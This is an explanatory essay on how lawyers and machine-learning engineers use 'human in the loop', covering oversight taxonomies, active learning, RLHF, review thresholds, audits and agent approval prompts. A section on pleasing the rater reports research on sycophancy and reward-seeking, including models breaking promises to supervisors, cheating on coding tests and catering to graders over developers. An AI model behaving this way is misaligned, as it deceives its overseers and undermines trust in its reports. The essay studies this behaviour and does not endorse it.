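# What "human in the loop" means to lawyers and to machine learning engineers

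## Where the phrase comes from and the places a human can stand

"Human in the loop" commonly describes automated systems in which a person plays some part. Engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors all use the phrase, but the part they have in mind varies a great deal. An engineer at a company that builds a language model might say "we have a human in the loop" because the company paid contractors last year to rank the model's answers, then trained the model on those rankings. A lawyer might say the same about a client, a lender, that has a loan officer sign each refusal before the applicant receives it. Both would be telling the truth, although the contractors never saw a loan application and the officer has no influence on how the model works.

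Everyday definitions are loose enough to cover both the lawyers' and the engineers' meanings. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses the phrase for giving guidance, correcting errors and making final decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes people who label data, validate outputs or make decisions.

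Lawyers tend to mean something narrower. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, defines the human in the loop as a person involved in one particular decision that an algorithm also helps to make. They chose this definition because lawmakers usually think this way. They read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as concerned with the person involved when the algorithm is used, rather than when it is designed or trained. This definition includes the lawyer's loan officer but excludes the engineer's contractors. The professors also call their definition misleading, because its focus on a single decision hides the people who choose the training data, design the system and carry out its conclusions.

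### Aviation, weapons and machine learning

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase's history. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three fields, aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the human has a different job in each.

In aviation, the loop was literally a control loop, which measures what a machine is doing, compares that with a target, corrects the difference and measures again. Smith (1967) wrote a volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* for NASA titled "Man in the Loop". Smith explained that early aircraft were unstable without the pilot's constant corrections. Autopilots later took over that work, and the pilot's main role changed from stabilising element to "systems manager". Engineers of the period modelled the pilot much like any other component, with a gain, a lag and a reaction delay of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

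Smith also saw a problem that remains even though the hardware has changed. A pilot in command needs enough information to judge the situation and a way to interrupt the automatic controls. But to take over a loop after interrupting it, the pilot must already have been monitoring it closely. Smith concluded that a designer might as well make such a pilot an essential part of the loop, even where an automatic system could do the job efficiently.

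Writers on weapons turned the phrase into a scale of human control. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a human-in-the-loop weapon fires only on a person's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. By then, the US Air Force was predicting that humans would "no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'".

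The scale was hard to apply to some weapons, such as C-RAM, a US system in the same report that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. One US Army publication said that an operator certifies the target, which sounds like giving a command. Peter W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare, said that the operator could only veto, had half a second to do so, and had colleagues who rarely challenged the machine. He added that humans took part in the decision mainly through the initial programming. Human Rights Watch treated a weapon as effectively out of the loop if human supervision was too limited to matter.

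The US directive on autonomy in weapons uses its own terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches "semi-autonomous" to in the loop, "human-supervised" to on the loop, and fully autonomous to out of the loop. The match is imperfect because the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also includes human-supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. The labels also don't amount to a requirement for a human in the loop, since US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

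Machine learning engineers use the phrase for a different loop, in which people help a system learn. In active learning, for example, the system selects the examples it predicts with the least confidence, a person labels them, the system trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accept that this is a genuine loop but point out that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight. They are more doubtful that systems that make decisions contain a loop. A flight controller's instructions return to the machine whose sensors supplied the data, whereas a decision about a person does not normally flow back to the many sources behind it. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the human is there for learning or for decision-making.

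Mitchell and colleagues argue that the three lineages have converged in AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. A user who approves an agent's next step is supposed to prevent harm, as a pilot would, and to authorise a consequential action, as a weapons operator would. The developer may then use that approval to train the next model.

### Training and deployment, model and decision

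A model is a large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a score or a paragraph of text. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers over many examples to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. Deployment is when someone runs the trained model on real cases. The numbers usually stay fixed while the model handles a case, but the developer may retrain it later.

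A decision is what an organisation does in a particular case, such as refusing a loan. The model's output may determine the decision completely or be one consideration among several, and a single model can be used in many thousands of decisions. The engineer's contractors worked on the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to favour outputs people rate highly. Their rankings changed the model's general tendencies but didn't decide any loan application. The loan officer does that, one application at a time, without changing the model.

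The two kinds of human often also work for different organisations. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system (or has someone develop it) and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. If the lender bought its system from the engineer's company, that company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

The provider and the deployer draw the line between design time and runtime differently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe the provider's runtime as everything from first deployment until the system's retirement. Within that period, the deployer repeatedly sets the system up, runs it and inspects the results. When the lender changes a threshold between two runs, that is design time for the lender but runtime for the provider.

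### A gate or a switch

Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, think that much of the trouble comes from the image of standing "in" or "on" something. They propose a causal test instead, in which one asks what a decision process would produce if a particular person contributed nothing.

A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A draft refusal that has no force until someone signs it is not yet an effective decision. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override it, or change the process itself.

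The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto can be very small in the design of a screen. On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, one level has the computer carry out its suggestion if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. On that scale, the change is one more step towards machine control, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the human has. If the officer is off sick, an approval requirement means that refusals pile up and applicants wait, while a veto window lets the refusals go out without anyone having looked at them.

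Baum and Laux distinguish three modes for people on the loop, based on when they act. In the synchronous mode, the person can intervene before the decision at hand takes effect. In the asynchronous mode, the person reviews past operation, for example from daily logs, and corrects how the system will behave in future. In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits and permissions before the system acts, then revises them based on what it did. The table applies the test to four arrangements the lender might choose.

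| Arrangement | If the officer does nothing | Can the officer still change this refusal? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sign-off | The refusal never takes effect | Yes | In the loop |
| One-hour veto window | The refusal takes effect after an hour | Yes, within the hour | On the loop, synchronous |
| Weekly audit of past refusals | The refusal has already taken effect | No, the audit affects later cases | On the loop, asynchronous |
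| Limits set in advance and regularly revised | The system decides within the existing limits | No, the limits govern cases in general | On the loop, anticipatory |

A mandatory sign-off is still a gate when it becomes routine. An officer who signs two hundred refusals without reading them is in the loop, because the refusals would not exist without the signatures. Crootof and colleagues likewise count people who are unable to do their job effectively, while other legal scholars reserve the phrase for people with some meaningful influence. Baum and Laux use "in the loop" to describe a causal position and distinguish it from human oversight, which requires a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They place that person on the loop, since an overseer stands outside the process and corrects it. *What UI Design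 Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their scheme and concludes that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

The same person can hold both positions, and in a small office may have to. Baum and Laux accept this but regard it as a design problem, because someone whose job is to keep the process moving may lose the critical distance an overseer needs. They suggest, as one remedy, that an independent person review the overall pattern of decisions.

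With a veto window, an officer who reviews a refusal and lets it stand does not causally affect it. The review is still useful because the officer would have stopped a bad refusal. But nobody can tell from the result alone whether the officer reviewed the refusal carefully and agreed or never looked at it.

How to classify the weekly audit depends on when decisions take effect. If the lender holds refusals until after a periodic review, Baum and Laux call the arrangement "synchronous with latency", because the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect, however long the delay. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with their treatment of sign-offs. If the batch of refusals cannot go out without the reviewer's release, the reviewer seems to be a gate. The reviewer is clearly a switch only if the batch goes out at a fixed hour whether or not anyone has read it.

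The anticipatory mode is the most recent of these ideas, and the closest to what engineers do when they shape a system beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so the research leader writes rules and specifies when the agent must hand a matter back, then later inspects the logs and revises the rules.

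Every design choice constrains what a system will do later, so Baum and Laux need a way to keep this mode from covering all of engineering. They require the human's work to take place during the provider's runtime, target a live decision process, and address a specific context of use. The person must also be able to revisit the work after seeing how the system behaves. If the contractors finished last year's rankings before release and were judging the model's answers in general, the rankings do not meet these conditions. Under this test, the contractors did design work and were neither in the loop nor on it.

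The test also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Crootof and colleagues make a similar point with an elevator. It is fully automatic if the task is moving to a chosen floor, but has a human in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor.

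The lender has this problem too. Its officer signs refusals, but suppose approvals go out automatically. If the process is "deciding applications", the officer is not in the loop, because some decisions go out without a signature. The officer is not on the loop either, because refusals do not go out by default. The definitions give a clear answer only if refusals and approvals are treated as separate processes. The officer is then a gate for refusals and has no place in approvals.

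This taxonomy is a scholarly proposal, not the law's own vocabulary. Baum and Laux say that they are arguing for a scheme rather than surveying existing usage, and that they do not aim to explain the AI Act's terms. Article 22 of the GDPR refers to decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. A court applying either provision has to interpret those words, wherever the taxonomy would place the human.

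Scholars have not settled on one scheme either. Crootof and colleagues count some people on the loop as in the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a third position, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. Baum and Laux divide that work between the anticipatory and asynchronous modes. Wilson and colleagues prefer to drop the metaphor for decision systems and describe who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect.

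## How people shape a model during training

People contribute to a model's training in two main ways. The older is labelling examples, so that the model learns to sort new ones. The other is writing or comparing answers, so that the model learns what a good answer looks like. In both cases, people's judgements influence the numbers that make up the model.

### Labelling the examples a model is least sure of

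Much of the time people spend labelling can be wasted. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) considered a program that has to recognise news stories on one subject. If one story in a thousand is on that subject and a person has time to label 500, a random sample will usually contain none, so the program would have no examples of what it has to recognise.

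Their solution, uncertainty sampling, became the classic form of active learning, the cycle of selecting, labelling and retraining. It starts with a rough classifier and continues as long as the person is willing to label.

With two categories, the model is least certain about the stories whose probability is closest to 0.5. With three or more, engineers have to choose how to measure uncertainty. Suppose the lender's software sorts borrowers' letters into complaints, requests for more time to pay, and routine notices. The table shows the probabilities it gives each category for three letters, followed by three common measures of uncertainty.

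| Letter | Complaint | More time | Routine | 1 minus top probability | Gap between top two | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.54 |

The "least confidence" method subtracts each letter's top probability from 1 and sends the person the letter with the highest result, which is C. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) presents this method as an intuitive way to start. The margin method selects the letter with the smallest gap between its top two probabilities, which is B. The entropy method adds up −p × log₂ p over the categories and selects the letter with the highest total, which is again C. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. According to *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), margin mostly finds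 confusion between two labels, while entropy finds confusion among all of them.

All three methods skip letter A. That saves work if the model is right about it, but if the model is confidently wrong, this process will not reveal the mistake. Lewis and Gale listed this problem, underestimated uncertainty, among the weaknesses of relying on a single classifier.

Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on 319,463 Associated Press headlines and ten topics. Each run began with three relevant headlines and added four labelled headlines in each of 249 rounds. Uncertainty sampling cut the number of labels needed for a given level of effectiveness by as much as 500-fold. During the test, the software looked up labels that Lewis and Gale had derived from the agency's keywords, instead of asking a person to label each headline.

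*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 language-technology practitioners around the start of 2025. Uncertainty sampling was the dominant method in the 33 recent projects with human annotators. The most common reason for stopping was that the budget had run out (39%), ahead of a satisfactory result on a held-out test set (30%).

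Language models now do some of the labelling too. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes their labels as far cheaper than human ones. Some pipelines use both, such as the Google process summarised in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025). A language model labels a large pool of examples, and a clustering step finds where its positive and negative labels overlap. Human experts then label only those borderline examples, which are very few but hard to classify. Google reported needing up to 10,000 times less training data.

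In active learning, the label is used to train the next version of the model, and there may be nobody waiting for a decision on the letter. A lawyer could easily mistake this for case review, because a system in use can apply the same kind of confidence score to hand live cases to a person.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward model

Labels work when there is a right category. A polite explanation of a loan agreement doesn't have one, but most people can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns that ability into training data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) treats the three-stage method used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT as the standard recipe.

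*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The team started from GPT-3, a model that had learned to continue text from the internet and often ignored what users asked for. In the first stage, contractors wrote demonstrations, which were examples of the answers they wanted to see. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these, using about 13,000 prompts.

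In the second stage, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The team used comparisons from 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number. It is trained to give higher numbers to answers that contractors would prefer.

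A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects those numbers to people's choices. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), then:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(z) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change it.

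During training, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the contractor's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the model scored the preferred answer 1 point above the other answer, and about 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty, which brings its scores more in line with the contractors' rankings.

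The third stage is policy optimisation. "Policy" is the technical name for the model in training, seen as a rule for producing answers. The policy writes answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In simplified form, the goal is to maximise:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

- x is a prompt and y is an answer that the policy writes to it.
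- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- E means the average over many prompts and answers.
- π is the policy, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the end of the first stage.
- KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x.
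- β sets how much that movement costs.

Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as likely as it was in the frozen copy. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the answer loses 0.23 from its score. The change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the answer highly enough to make up for that loss. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange answers that score well only because the reward model was never trained to score anything like them. Engineers call this over-optimisation.

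The third stage used no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, so the contractors did not have to read them. OpenAI could collect more rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the last two stages, although most of its comparisons came from models that had only been through the first stage.

The method worked well by the standards of 2022. The largest InstructGPT model was the same size as GPT-3, and contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

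### Who the raters were and how often they agreed

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It selected them with a test of how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with its researchers. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues say this group does not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them.

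The contractors' rankings reflected OpenAI's guidance as well as their own tastes. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The instructions put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation, because those were what OpenAI really cared about. By then, rankings collected under the earlier instructions had already shaped the model.

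Contractors who produced training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group who produced none agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the consensus within each group was real but limited.

Some of the disagreement comes from hard comparisons and hurried reading. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and about 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

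InstructGPT's contractors mostly had neither remedy, because OpenAI saved money by collecting only one label for most comparisons. A single label can't show whether a second person would have disagreed. Even if the data revealed a split, the reward model would still give each answer a single score, so a dispute about values would show up only as a smaller gap between two scores. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the average preference may be the wrong target in such cases, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group whose members' views should perhaps count for more.

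### What pipelines use now

By 2026, RLHF was one part of a longer process that engineers call post-training. Lambert describes several methods that replace or supplement the contractors' rankings.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, still starts from pairs of answers, one of them preferred, but doesn't use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. Lambert explains that this solves the same optimisation problem with fewer components. DPO changes the engineering far more than the human's role, since someone or something still has to choose between the answers.

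Another AI model often chooses which of two answers is better. In this method, called AI feedback, people write principles, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty", and a language model applies them to pairs of answers. One version is called constitutional AI. Developers can also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. A person who writes a principle may influence many comparisons without reading any of them.

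A third approach uses automatic checks instead of human preferences when a computer can check the result. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns a reward if its answer to a mathematics problem is correct or its code passes a set of tests. People still use their judgement to choose the problems and write the tests. If a test misses something that matters, the model can earn the full reward without doing what its developers wanted.

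Lambert's book describes two recipes that combine these methods. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, learned from about a million examples of instructions and answers, most of them written by other models. It then trained on about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relied much more on checkable problems, but its developers still used reward models of general preferences in the last stage to refine the result.

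Some newer training methods first train separate specialist models, for example in coding or mathematics, then use them to teach a single final model. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. The final model learns from the specialists' behaviour, which puts one more step between it and any person's judgement.

The companies behind the leading models have not published their full methods, so it is hard to say how much human judgement remains. People still decide what to train for, write the principles and tests, and supply preferences about qualities such as tone that no program can check. Practitioners also had doubts about replacing human data. In Romberg and colleagues' survey, only 30% of respondents who had run short of labelled data agreed that AI-generated training data was a workable solution for their own tasks. That was almost two years ago, and models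 have improved a great deal since.

An engineer who says a model had a human in the loop during training could mean that forty people ranked its answers or that one team wrote a page of principles, so a lender buying the model would need to ask which the engineer meant.

### What the work leaves behind

All these methods change the numbers in a model, called its weights. One contractor's ranking slightly alters the reward model, as do thousands of other rankings. The reward model's scores then alter the policy's weights, which the policy uses for every later answer. Nobody can normally identify which part of an answer came from a particular contractor.

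Through training, a few dozen contractors can affect millions of conversations, including some in languages the contractors don't speak. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in French or answer questions about computer code. Ouyang and colleagues saw this as evidence that the model had learned a general notion of following instructions.

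Nobody has reviewed most of what the model does. The InstructGPT contractors could not see where a prompt came from or where the answer would appear. They might have ranked two explanations of a credit score without knowing whether the reader was a student or someone about to lose a home.

Suppose the lender uses the finished model to assess an application, and the applicant asks who considered it. The provider may have kept the rankings, the instructions to contractors and the test results. Those records could show that the contractors preferred clear and cautious answers when ranking responses to other prompts, but they would contain no judgement about this applicant, whose file did not exist when the contractors did their work. An officer's signature on the application, even a careless one, would at least concern this applicant. A later section covers how the law treats that difference.

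### Pleasing the rater

A reward records what a rater approved of, which can differ from what is true or useful. A rater who can't check a claim may prefer a confident, agreeable falsehood to an awkward truth, and training will then make such falsehoods more common. Researchers call the resulting flattery sycophancy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that models have an incentive to exploit quirks in the labelling process. It added that testing a model with the same labellers who trained it would not reveal this, because a model that had learned their quirks would do well.

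InstructGPT picked up a habit of hedging, perhaps partly from the contractors who rated its answers. When someone asked what would happen if you fired a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They suspected that this led the contractors to favour hedged answers, and that the reward model learned the same preference.

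A more serious possibility is that a model learns to work out what will score well, and to do it even when it knows its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It uses "grader" to mean whatever scores the model, such as a reward model in training or a monitor later on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

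Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that serves the grader usually behaves the same as one that serves its developers. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what a model had learned about the grader.

Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of writing a list in code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents only described the preferences and never showed an AI system acting on them. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured how much more often each style appeared when the grader favoured it than when users did. The difference would be about zero if neither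 party's preferences affected the model's choice of style. It would be negative if the model followed users' preferences over the grader's.

The documents had to give the grader and another party opposing preferences. In early trials where they gave only one party's preference, models attributed it to everyone else too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise the test and behave accordingly.

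They applied the method to four snapshots from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had received no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose from the early snapshots to the late ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and a fictional EU law. Something about the training had made the grader in particular more influential.

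A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. The early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time.

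The late snapshot was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the 87% rate afterward does not mean that the documents taught the model to lie. The striking result is the fall to 9% when the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly preferred a finished task. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

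Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on other models. One, trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The method was less reliable with a model that the team had trained to please users. On three of four sets of tasks, that model still leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original had leaned that way and the extra training was too weak to reverse it.

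The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. It doesn't show how the released version of o3 behaves, since the snapshots had not been through safety training. The documents also described an automatic code grader, so applying the result to human raters requires a further inference, although a reward model built from their rankings is also a grader as the researchers use the term.

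If the result does carry over, a model's high scores from human raters are a weaker reason to rely on human work during training, because a reward-seeking model would also score well. Højmark and colleagues add that penalising such a model's bad behaviour may only teach it what graders check for. More ratings of the same kind would not necessarily help, because the model already acts to get high ratings.

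## Review queues, escalation and approval prompts

Once a model is in use, an organisation has to decide which outputs a person will check. Checking everything usually costs too much, so the system finishes some cases itself and sends others to a review queue. It can choose which cases to send based on the model's confidence, as in active learning.

### One month at the lender

Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a month, and its model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay. The lender sets two thresholds. The system automatically approves applicants who score above the upper threshold and refuses those who score below the lower one. An officer decides the cases in between, spending about five minutes on each. Someone also checks a random 1% of the automatic decisions.

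| Route | Applications | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 5,000 | None |
| Automatic refusal | 3,500 | None |
| Review queue | 1,500 | 125 hours |
| Audit of automatic outcomes | 85 of the 8,500 | About 14 hours, at ten minutes each |

The officers are in the loop only for the 1,500 queued applications. If they refuse half of those, the lender sends 4,250 refusals a month, 82% of them before anyone has opened the file.

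The lender could have officers review the automatic refusals too. An officer might need ten minutes to work out why the model refused someone and whether it was right. Reviewing all 3,500 refusals this way would add about 583 hours of work a month, which would require roughly four more full-time staff. If officers spent one minute on each, the reviews would take only 58 hours, and the lender could still report that a person had checked every refusal.

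### Where to put the threshold

The classic method for setting a threshold is Chow's rule, which *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces to two papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. The rule compares what a system gains by answering with what it gains by holding back. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and withholding the answer earns nothing. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns this much on average:

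p − (1 − p) × λ

The result is zero or more when p is at least λ / (1 + λ). If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, the model should answer whenever it is at least 50% sure. The threshold rises to 80% if the penalty is four times the reward, and to 95% if it is nineteen times the reward. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies the rule in this form to AI agents that answer questions using medical databases.

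The right threshold therefore depends on the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust it when the stakes change. A lender that used the same threshold for a €500 loan and a mortgage would have this problem.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) expresses the cost of human review as a share of the loss that review would prevent. If that share is 20%, a person should review a case when the chance of a fault is above 20%.

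The formula doesn't specify whose losses to count. A bad loan may cost the lender thousands of euros. A wrongful refusal costs the lender only the profit on one loan, but the applicant may lose a home. If the lender counts only its own losses, officers following the formula will check risky approvals and leave many doubtful refusals to the model.

### When the reviewer can be wrong too

Unlike a plain confidence threshold, learning to defer takes account of how good the reviewer is. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier that predicts the answer together with a "rejector" that chooses whether the classifier or a human expert should decide. The aim is for the classifier and the expert together to do better than either would alone.

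*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) assigns a loss to each choice the system can make. The loss from deferring to the expert is the expert's error plus a penalty, which can represent the expert's time, and the loss from not deferring is the model's error plus any penalty of its own. If the model has no extra penalty, the system should defer a case when the model's expected error exceeds the expert's expected error plus the penalty for deferring.

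The table shows this for three applications, assuming that every mistake costs the same and that a review costs 3% as much as a mistake.

| Application | Model's expected loss | Officer's expected loss | Officer plus review | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary borderline case | 12% | 8% | 11% | Officer |
| Almost no credit history | 40% | 39% | 42% | Model |
| New job that the officer can confirm by phone | 6% | 1% | 4% | Officer |

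A confidence threshold would send the applicant with almost no credit history to an officer first, because the model's confidence is lowest for that case. But the officer would be guessing too, so the review would take time and hardly improve accuracy. The applicant with the new job would probably never reach an officer, although a phone call would resolve the case. *Removable Defects* cites a 2016 proof that, when the range of possible models is restricted, the best rule for handing over cases may not be a threshold on the model's confidence.

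Many people will think it wrong to leave the 40% case to the model, and there may be good reasons to involve an officer anyway. The applicant may want to explain something, or the law may require a person. The rule doesn't account for such reasons unless someone puts a value on them.

Learning to defer also needs data that a lender may not have. The engineers must know what officers decided in past cases and what the right decision was. The lender can see whether its borrowers repaid, but it usually doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

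When there is more than one possible reviewer, the same comparison becomes a rule for escalation. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests giving each expert a cost equal to their weighted error rate plus a fixed fee. Suppose the lender also has a senior underwriter whose fee is 9%. The underwriter would be wrong on 4% of ordinary borderline cases, for a total of 13%, so the officer, at 11%, is the better choice. On a complicated case involving self-employed income, the model's loss might be 30%, the officer's total 23% and the underwriter's 15%, so the case should go straight to the underwriter.

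Officers will also see cases that the routing rule misjudged. They can escalate these only if the screen gives them a way to do so and someone senior has time to take the case.

### Calibration and audits

All these rules rely on the model's probabilities being accurate. A model is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at other levels. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence* calibrates its estimates before applying Chow's rule, because the rule is optimal only when the probabilities are accurate.

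Suppose the lender's model makes 3,500 automatic refusals with an average confidence of 95%. If it is well calibrated, about 175 of them are mistakes. If it is right only 85% of the time, about 525 are. The officers would not notice the difference, because none of those cases reach their queue.

The random audit is meant to find such mistakes, because it selects cases regardless of the model's confidence. But 85 cases is a small sample, with about 50 approvals and 35 refusals. Suppose a software fault wrongly refuses 70 people a month, or 2% of automatic refusals. The chance that a month's audit includes none of them is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49%. The chance of missing them all for six months is about 1%, but by then the lender has wrongly refused 420 people. If all 85 audited cases were refusals, the chance of missing the fault in any one month would fall to 18%.

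These figures hold only if the auditor recognises a wrong refusal on sight. The audit also comes after the decision, so it helps the wrongly refused applicants it identifies only if the lender reopens their cases.

Auditors can check the reviewers as well as the model. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the outputs that people review. A reviewer who misses them may need a break, a different task or more training. Managers can also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may start working to score well on the measure.

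For consequential cases, the lender could ask for a second review. If two officers each missed 8% of errors independently, both would miss only 0.64%, but they read the same file and see the same score, so they will tend to miss the same things. A second officer who can see the first one's decision may also simply agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues describe one remedy for AI recommendations that would work here too, which is to have people record their own view before they see the machine's.

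### How AI agents ask for permission

With AI agents, the routing problem comes up many times within a single task. A coding agent reads files, edits them, runs commands and uses the internet. Before some of these actions, it shows the user a permission prompt and waits for a yes or no.

Two settings usually determine when an agent asks for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox from the approval policy. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can change. The approval policy sets when it must ask, for example before it leaves the sandbox. Users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

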